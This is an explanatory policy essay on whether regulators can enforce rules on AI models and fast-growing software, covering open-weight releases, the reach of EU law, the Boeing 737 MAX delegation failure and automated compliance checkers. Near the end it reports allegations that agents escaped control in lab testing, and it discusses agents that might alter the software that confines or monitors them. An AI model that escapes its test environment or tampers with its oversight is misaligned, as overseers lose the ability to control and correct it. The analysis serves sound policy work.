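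Some open-weight models already have abilities that worry security researchers. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser. Regulators cannot withdraw GLM 5.3, but browser makers can respond by delivering fixes sooner.

A government that wants to prevent such releases has to act before publication, which in the United States raises the question in *Bernstein* again. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the code used for training, which engineers write and read, but not the weights, which only instruct a machine. A developer could answer that researchers exchange weights to study them. If it described those uses in detail, it would probably get further in court than Defense Distributed did. But it could still lose, as Corley did,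 because a judge can accept that a model is partly speech and still uphold a restriction on what it does.

Mark and Scher think courts could uphold a licence requirement for releasing models if the law set clear standards, required quick decisions, allowed appeals to a court and made the government justify each refusal. A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A federal judge accepted such an argument in 1979, when *The Progressive* magazine planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper printed similar information.

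Any test before release should include fine-tuning, since some users will try it. The EU's AI Act excuses providers of free, open-source models from some paperwork, unless the models pose systemic risk. Providers of models that do must assess and reduce the risk while they still hold the only copy.

### Developers out of reach

The EU applies its rules to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Commission's guidelines count uploading a model to a public download site as putting it on the market. A foreign provider generally needs a representative in the EU, who must resign and tell the AI Office if the provider breaks the rules. These duties work well against a company that wants European customers, because the Commission can restrict its sales.

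The American firm Clearview AI is an example of a company that doesn't need those customers. It collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. Between 2022 and 2024, data-protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it about €96 million in total, including a French penalty for ignoring an earlier order. Clearview replied that EU law did not apply to it because it had no office or customers there. American courts generally refuse to collect another country's fines, so the regulators could do little without assets to seize. When the Dutch authority announced its fine in 2024, it said that the earlier ones did not seem to have changed Clearview's conduct and that it was investigating whether the directors were personally liable.

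American courts had more success. In 2022 Clearview settled an Illinois case by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies throughout the United States. European regulators did better against the tool's users. Sweden's data protection authority fined the country's police in 2021 for using it, and the Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they risked fines too.

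European regulators can penalize some Chinese laboratories more easily than others. Alibaba makes the Qwen models and also owns AliExpress, which sells to millions of Europeans, so a fine could hurt its European business. A smaller laboratory that only uploads weights may have no business in Europe. DeepSeek told Italy's privacy authority in January 2025 that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights. Yet about a year later, DeepSeek settled a separate Italian case by promising to warn users more clearly that its chatbot can make things up.

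Evidence is harder to get than promises. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give foreign law-enforcement bodies data stored in China without official approval, so a laboratory could cite that law when refusing to give the AI Office its test logs. Chinese regulators could demand the logs themselves, but the rules they have applied to chatbots since 2023 are mainly about content and do not cover models that companies never offer to the public in China.

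Some laboratories also train models that fall below the size thresholds. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about 2.8 million hours of chip time. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the total would be roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 4% of California's.

### Hosts, clouds, chips and customers

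When an enforcer can't reach the developer, it can try to reach the companies that people depend on to get or run the code.

| Point of control | What it can stop | What gets past it | Cost to lawful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites, such as Hugging Face and GitHub | Easy downloads of a known file | Altered copies, file-sharing networks, hosts in other countries | Researchers lose material they were studying |
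| Cloud companies | Large training runs and services on rented chips | Small jobs, and anyone who owns a server | Providers have to watch what customers do |
| Chip makers and exporters | New large training runs in a targeted country | Models already published, and chips made locally | Laboratories that broke no rule lose computing power too |
| Large commercial users | Use in products sold by established companies | Criminals and hobbyists | Businesses pay more or lose a tool they can inspect |

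Hosting sites act quickly but often remove too much. When the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, GitHub took down its source code and suspended developers' accounts. A month later the Treasury explained that people could lawfully discuss and publish the code, and GitHub restored it. While the pressure lasted, the project's website went offline and other companies blocked access to the pools. Deposits fell by about two thirds in the following month, according to the analysis company Chainalysis. The hackers could still use the pools because the programs stayed on the ledger, but they had fewer honest users to hide among.

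A cloud company can close a customer's account in minutes, but it has to know which one to close. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per weight, so it fits on one server with eight H100 chips. Thousands of ordinary customers rent servers like that. To find the few who were using a forbidden model, the company would have to inspect everyone's work, including hospitals' records and law firms' files.

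Chip controls are the strongest measure against new models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the Commerce Department has tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases as a result. The article estimates that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. But DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, and data centres in the region now have capacity they cannot fill. Export controls also restrict careful and careless laboratories alike, so a Chinese company gains nothing by running the safety tests that a Western regulator wants. Washington could change that by offering chips to laboratories that let inspectors in, though it would then have to trust the inspections.

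Established businesses are probably the easiest to control, because they have assets, lawyers and a reputation. Under existing European guidelines, a company takes on the provider's duties if it builds a model into a product for sale in the EU when the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's release. The company can test the model but cannot produce training records that only the developer has, so in practice it may have to drop the model, which would hurt some businesses. In 2025 Airbnb's chief executive said that its customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap.

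### The case for publishing

Published code lets people other than its author check whether it works. Cryptographers trust a cipher mainly because many experts have tried to break it and failed. Bernstein went on to design ChaCha20, a published cipher that now protects a large share of web traffic. The export rules were therefore restricting a researcher whose later work made ordinary people safer. Published weights likewise let outside AI safety researchers retrain a model to see whether a safeguard holds, or compare two models to find out whether one descends from the other, without a developer deciding what they may look at.

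Customers are also vulnerable when one company controls a model. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in June 2026, customers lost access for 19 days. A business running an open-weight model on its own machines would have kept its access. A hospital that runs an open-weight model itself can also keep patients' records inside the building. Even Tornado Cash had uses that most people would defend. One of the men who sued the Treasury had used it to donate to Ukraine without exposing himself to Russian hackers.

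These benefits are strongest for ordinary software, which usually does limited harm and has faults that someone can patch. They are weaker for a model that gives its users a dangerous skill, because each copy can spread the skill and a later patch doesn't change existing copies. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration considered this trade-off, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox are the kind of evidence it wanted the government to collect. An American limit on open weights would leave GLM 5.3 available and would mainly restrict American developers such as Amazon, whose best open model is about three months behind China's.

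## Whether enforcement can keep up with the volume of software

An enforcer with power over developers still needs staff to use it, and the amount of code is growing much faster than any regulator's staff. GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, had more than 225 million developers in September 2026. Its annual report, *Octoverse* (2025), put the number at 180 million a year earlier. GitHub's users made 34.3 billion commits (saved sets of changes) in the year to September 2026, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese summary of the latest report. Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* (2026) puts the comparable figure for 2025 at 12.9 billion.

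Much of the growth came at the end of the period. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026) gives 1.4 billion commits for April, 2.9 billion for August and 7.4 billion for September. These figures are only a rough guide, because the annual total leaves out spam and identifiable bots, which the monthly figures may include, and a commit can be anything from one corrected letter to a whole program.

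GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) links the record to developers who work with AI agents. Agents wrote the first draft of 17 percent of pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project) in March and more than 40 percent in September. Leading AI laboratories say that AI writes most of their code.

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. In October, The New Indian Express put the total at about 125. The Commission's figures also vary a little. Commissioner Virkkunen told Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members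 of European Commission's AI Office*.

Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Christoph. Hiring them will be hard. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, and was free from much of the usual government bureaucracy. At least two of the AI Office's staff moved to the institute in 2025.

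### What 160 people could review

Suppose a model review takes five people three months. If the AI Office had Pour Demain's 160 people and all of them reviewed models, they could form 32 teams and complete 128 reviews a year. The present safety unit of 38 could form seven teams and complete 28. Both totals are generous, because some staff would also have to write guidelines, answer companies' letters and defend decisions in court.

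If ten frontier developers each released four important models a year, 128 reviews would allow three for each of the 40 models, perhaps covering the model itself, the test environment and the company's security. With 28 reviews, the office would have to leave 12 models unexamined.

The same 160 people could review only a tiny fraction of software in general. If each of them read one commit a minute for 1,600 hours a year, they would read about 15 million in total. GitHub's users produced that many every hour and a half in September.

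One inspection of an app can cover millions of copies, because every phone with the same version normally has the same code. Inspectors of physical goods lack this advantage, since one car may have a bad weld that others don't. The work of enforcement grows with the number of different programs and versions, and AI agents are increasing both.

### Concentrating on a few developers

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk non-profit, told Soares that only about 35 people at the AI Office work on enforcement. She said they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. She suggested starting with cyber risks, without neglecting dangers that have not yet caused a visible incident. She thinks the first three to six months will shape enforcement for years.

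The argument for this approach is that the most dangerous abilities usually appear first in AI systems built by a handful of companies, which can also afford lawyers, test teams and inspectors. The same paperwork might put a start-up out of business.

The regulator's workload depends on which companies the legislature chooses to cover. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) reports that 10^26 training operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023. If the law covers companies that train models above that number of operations, the caseload grows as chips become cheaper and more companies can afford the training. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have limited this growth by also requiring that the training cost more than $100 million. Better algorithms shrink the caseload because they reduce the operations needed, and they can remove an important developer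 from it. Anthropic, for example, has models below 10^26 operations. A legislature could instead cover the ten companies that spend the most on AI research, regardless of model size. This would keep the caseload constant, though a company might split its budget among affiliates to avoid the list.

Officials can reach more companies with written requests than with inspections. The more than 30 companies that received the August requests about training data had all stayed out of the AI Office's informal talks, according to Mondaq. A request takes an official hours to write, and the company does most of the remaining work. But it can establish only whether a document exists and what the company says in it. The open letter that Uuk summarises asks the EU to build the capacity to check such answers, including how much computing power a company used and how its models scored in tests.

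Rules that cover only a few developers leave out companies that modify other people's models, and open-weight releases can bring dangerous abilities to the public within months. A small office that watches the leading developers gains time to warn browser makers, hospitals and others who will face the same abilities later.

### Delegating checks and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have long had too few engineers to check every design. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore authorises employees of aircraft makers to decide, on its behalf, whether parts of a design meet its rules. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees worked in the unit that did this, overseen by an FAA office of just over 40 people. From 2010 to 2017, when manufacturers' staff did much of this checking, no passenger on an American airline died in an accident.

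The Boeing 737 MAX exposed the weakness of the system. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which could push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose back down. Each time it activated, MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors. Boeing first told the FAA that MCAS could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests in 2016, its engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but the safety analysis that many FAA engineers relied on still gave the old figure.

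Faulty sensor readings triggered Boeing's MCAS flight-control software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total, and regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX. A US House committee later found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this result, but none of them told the agency. In a 2016 survey inside Boeing, 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

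The pressure on Boeing's staff resembles the pressure on auditors paid by the company they audit. The FAA's method of choosing what to delegate also failed. Officials kept the items they thought riskiest and gave Boeing most of the rest, but they judged the risk of MCAS from Boeing's early description. When Boeing later made the software more powerful, responsibility for reviewing it did not automatically return to the FAA.

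An AI regulator that relied on developers' own test reports, or on verification organisations, could make the same mistake. A company might describe a model as a small update and then give it new tools or more freedom to act. The law could require the company to send a delegated item back to the regulator whenever the item changes beyond a stated limit. For a model, that limit might be a rise in its score on a hacking test or a new ability to run commands outside its own machine.

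In 2020 Congress gave the FAA the power to approve the individuals who work in these units and made it illegal for managers to pressure them. The FAA had already taken over the final inspection of each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing do these inspections again in alternate weeks, so that FAA officials still inspect a sample of the aircraft themselves.

### Duties for everyone and inspections for some

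The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers nearly every product with software that connects to a device or network, from baby monitors to operating systems. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents, sending a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The other duties begin on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws, list the software components inside them and provide security updates, usually for at least five years. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

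Most manufacturers will assess their own products, and only riskier kinds, such as firewalls, need to be assessed by an outside body. National authorities can test products on the market, and several countries can inspect the same type of product at once, which the Act calls a sweep.

Programmers who publish free software outside any commercial activity have no duties under the Act. Foundations that support open-source projects must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities, but officials cannot fine them. A company that builds a volunteer's code into a product it sells is responsible for that code. These rules place the burden on businesses that earn money from the software and give them a reason to help fix it.

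Inspecting samples works better for measuring a problem than for catching offenders. If an authority tests 385 products chosen at random, it can estimate the share that break the rules to within about five percentage points, whether the market has 10,000 products or ten million. But if there are 100,000 products, each has a 0.4 percent chance of inspection. A manufacturer that compared this chance with the likely fine might well ignore the rules.

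In practice the risk is higher, because security researchers, competitors and criminals examine products on sale. A researcher who finds a hole can report it, and an attack that exploits one starts the manufacturer's 24-hour reporting deadline. The Act therefore suits a router much better than an unreleased AI model, which outsiders can't buy and examine. It also covers a service on the manufacturer's own servers only when a product depends on that service, so it would have little bearing on a hacking test inside a laboratory.

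### Having machines check compliance

Programmers already use automated checks on a scale no group of inspectors could match. GitHub's system for running automatic tests and other tasks ran 3.26 billion times in September, according to *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026). @IT reports that another GitHub tool, which blocks developers from accidentally publishing passwords and access keys, made 5.8 billion scans over the year. Developers accepted more than 30 million changes from a third tool, Dependabot, which proposes updates to outdated components.

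Those tools enforce narrow rules, and breaking them leaves a recognisable pattern in the text. The program that searched Volkswagen's engine software for cheating also looked for such a pattern, and it analysed 924 firmware images in about 30 hours of computing time. A regulator could automate much more enforcement by writing rules that a machine can check, such as a ban on any network connection in the configuration files of a test site.

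Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that no amount of manual work could keep large AI systems compliant, because the systems change before human assessors finish. They propose two automated functions. An Inspector would gather information about a system and diagnose any breach in enough detail for repairs to begin. A Mechanic would then alter the data, code or model and run the Inspector again, repeating this until the Inspector found no breach. The repaired system could go straight back into use without a person's approval.

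Marino and Lane require the Inspector to have complete, current information, and someone must be able to verify any information that comes from an untrusted source. They describe such remote verification as an open problem. They are also more concerned about the Inspector passing a faulty system than rejecting a sound one, because a false pass can lead to harm.

O'Keefe and Frazier think AI agents will soon be able to run safety tests, watch for incidents, file reports and write to regulators cheaply. Some duties will stay expensive, such as running tests that need human judgement or waiting a required six months before release. They disagree about how much regulation AI needs, but jointly propose an "automatability trigger", under which a safety law takes effect only once a tool exists that can do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price.

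One proposed example is a law against exporting the weights of models that would substantially help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. It would begin to apply a month after the Commerce Secretary found a tool that could identify such models for no more than $10,000 per model tested, wrongly flagging at most 1 percent of harmless models and missing at most 1 percent of dangerous ones. If companies tested 1,000 models and ten were dangerous, the tool would on average catch all or nearly all of the ten but also flag about ten harmless ones. Human experts would then have to examine about 20 models instead of 1,000, and the tests would cost the companies up to $10 million.

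The trigger protects companies from a rule that nobody can yet follow cheaply. But if dangerous models arrive before the tool, the law will not apply, a risk O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge. Waiting makes more sense for a rule whose breach causes moderate, reversible harm than for one about pathogens, where a single failure could cause very serious harm. O'Keefe and Frazier also warn that someone could use the tool to train a model to be better at making pathogens.

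O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest rewarding companies that use approved tools. Officials might inspect these companies less often, or courts might presume they complied unless someone showed otherwise. Companies that gave the tool misleading information or manipulated it would lose this protection.

### Who checks the checker

The more often a company reruns an automated checker on a faulty system, the more likely the checker is to pass it by mistake. Suppose that the Inspector wrongly passes a faulty system one time in 20, and that its mistakes are independent from one version to the next. If the Mechanic makes 20 useless repairs, the chance that the Inspector passes at least one of the resulting versions is 64 percent. Because the repairs stop at the first pass, the company would then release a system that still breaks the rule, with a certificate of compliance. Limiting the number of attempts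 would help, as would a final test that wasn't used during the repairs.

Marino and Lane list unlearning and fine-tuning among the Mechanic's repair tools. Both take less computation than full retraining, but unlearning often only hides knowledge, which a little further training restores. An Inspector that checked only a model's answers could therefore approve one that still has the knowledge.

A second checker would help only if it made different mistakes. If two checkers each miss 1 percent of breaches independently, together they miss one in 10,000. If both run on the same AI model, they may miss the same breaches, leaving the combined miss rate close to 1 percent. The same problem arises when a model reviews code written by a copy of itself. The most capable checkers are likely to be the frontier developers' own models, so a regulator might end up renting its checker from a company it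 inspects.

Aviation is a better precedent for this problem than for delegation. When a company uses a tool in place of a check and nobody verifies the tool's output, DO-178C, the standard that authorities accept for aircraft software, requires the company to qualify the tool by providing evidence that it is reliable. The evidence must be stronger when a flaw in the tool could hide a more serious error.

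A regulator could test whether an AI checker is reliable enough to use by planting 300 varied breaches in a company's records. If it found all 300, the regulator could say with 95 percent confidence that the checker misses no more than about 1 percent of breaches of that kind. Officials would have to keep the planted cases secret and write new ones for each round, and people would still need to review a random sample of what the checker passed. The test would not show whether the checker catches breaches unlike the planted ones. The checker should also run where the agents it checks cannot alter its records.

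### Whether the scale defeats the law

The pessimistic view is that governments cannot regulate something that changes this fast. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report, based on more than 20 interviews, that describes the gap between AI and policy as one of the widest there has ever been between a technology and government. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, says that the Commission's working methods are unsuited to such rapid change. The figures on commits seem to support this pessimism.

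The number of commits is the wrong measure of the enforcement task, because it includes homework, websites for village football clubs and programs nobody will ever run. Tax, food-safety and traffic laws have an effect even though they cover far more events than officials could watch. The relevant comparison is between the number of inspectors and the number of places where a breach could do great harm. There may be only ten or twenty such places for training and testing the most capable models, and 160 competent people would be a substantial force for inspecting them.

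The optimistic view is that few actors matter and that the law can deter them without inspecting everything. American taxes provide good evidence for the second claim when a third party also reports to the government. The Internal Revenue Service audits fewer than one in a hundred individual returns. It estimates that people fail to report only about 1 percent of their wages, which employers also report and withhold tax from, but about 55 percent of income that nobody else reports, such as much of what small businesses earn. The audit rate alone can't explain that difference, so most of the compliance comes from third-party reporting.

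Chip suppliers and cloud companies know how much computing power an AI developer bought for a training run, but almost no outsiders can report on its internal tests. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, and the public knew of only a few cases. This suggests that deterrence works poorly inside laboratories, even when there are only a few of them. Verifiers stationed there could provide a second report to check against the company's own, if they were independent of the company.

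Whether only a few actors matter also depends on the harm. The claim is strongest for AI models escaping their test environments and for dangerous abilities that so far exist only in the newest models. It is wrong for ordinary security flaws, because any of millions of developers can introduce one, and attackers can use a flaw in a small component to reach thousands of companies. For those flaws, duties on every manufacturer combined with automated scanning will do more than a large team of inspectors in Brussels.

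### When agents do a laboratory's development work

Overseeing even ten developers could be too much for 160 people if AI agents did most of the work inside each company. According to a commentary that Uuk summarises, Anthropic reports having shifted a growing share of its development work to AI. If a laboratory's agents made 10,000 code changes a day, they would make about 900,000 during a three-month review, and the finished review would describe a version of the system that no longer existed.

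Rules that require a set amount of human effort would stop being useful. Requiring staff to spend 40 hours trying to break out of a test site does little if agents can do the equivalent in minutes, or if staff just start the agents and wait. The rule would have to require a result, such as finding a set number of planted weaknesses.

The evidence would change too, because a laboratory with fewer engineers has fewer potential whistleblowers and produces fewer emails like those that proved Volkswagen's intent. But agents can leave far more complete records than people do, including their instructions, commands and often their written reasoning. An enforcer would need a law requiring companies to keep these records, and software to search them. A developer could hardly avoid responsibility by saying that an agent made the decision, because the EU can fine for negligence, and leaving a safety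 duty to an unsupervised agent is negligent.

Officials can keep up with a laboratory like this if they inspect the controls that every change must pass through instead of the changes. A law could forbid agents to alter the software that confines or monitors them unless a named person approves. If one in 1,000 changes at the laboratory in the example affected that software, people would need to read ten a day, and an inspector could check the approvals against the version history.

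Requiring human approval for code changes works only if the approver reads them. On GitHub, developers merged 90 percent of agent-drafted pull requests within two weeks in September, compared with 83 percent in February, while the rate for other pull requests was about 86 percent in both months. Agents may have become better programmers or reviewers may have become less careful, and the figures fit either explanation. An inspector could test a particular laboratory's reviewers by submitting a harmless change that breaks a rule and seeing whether anyone rejects it.
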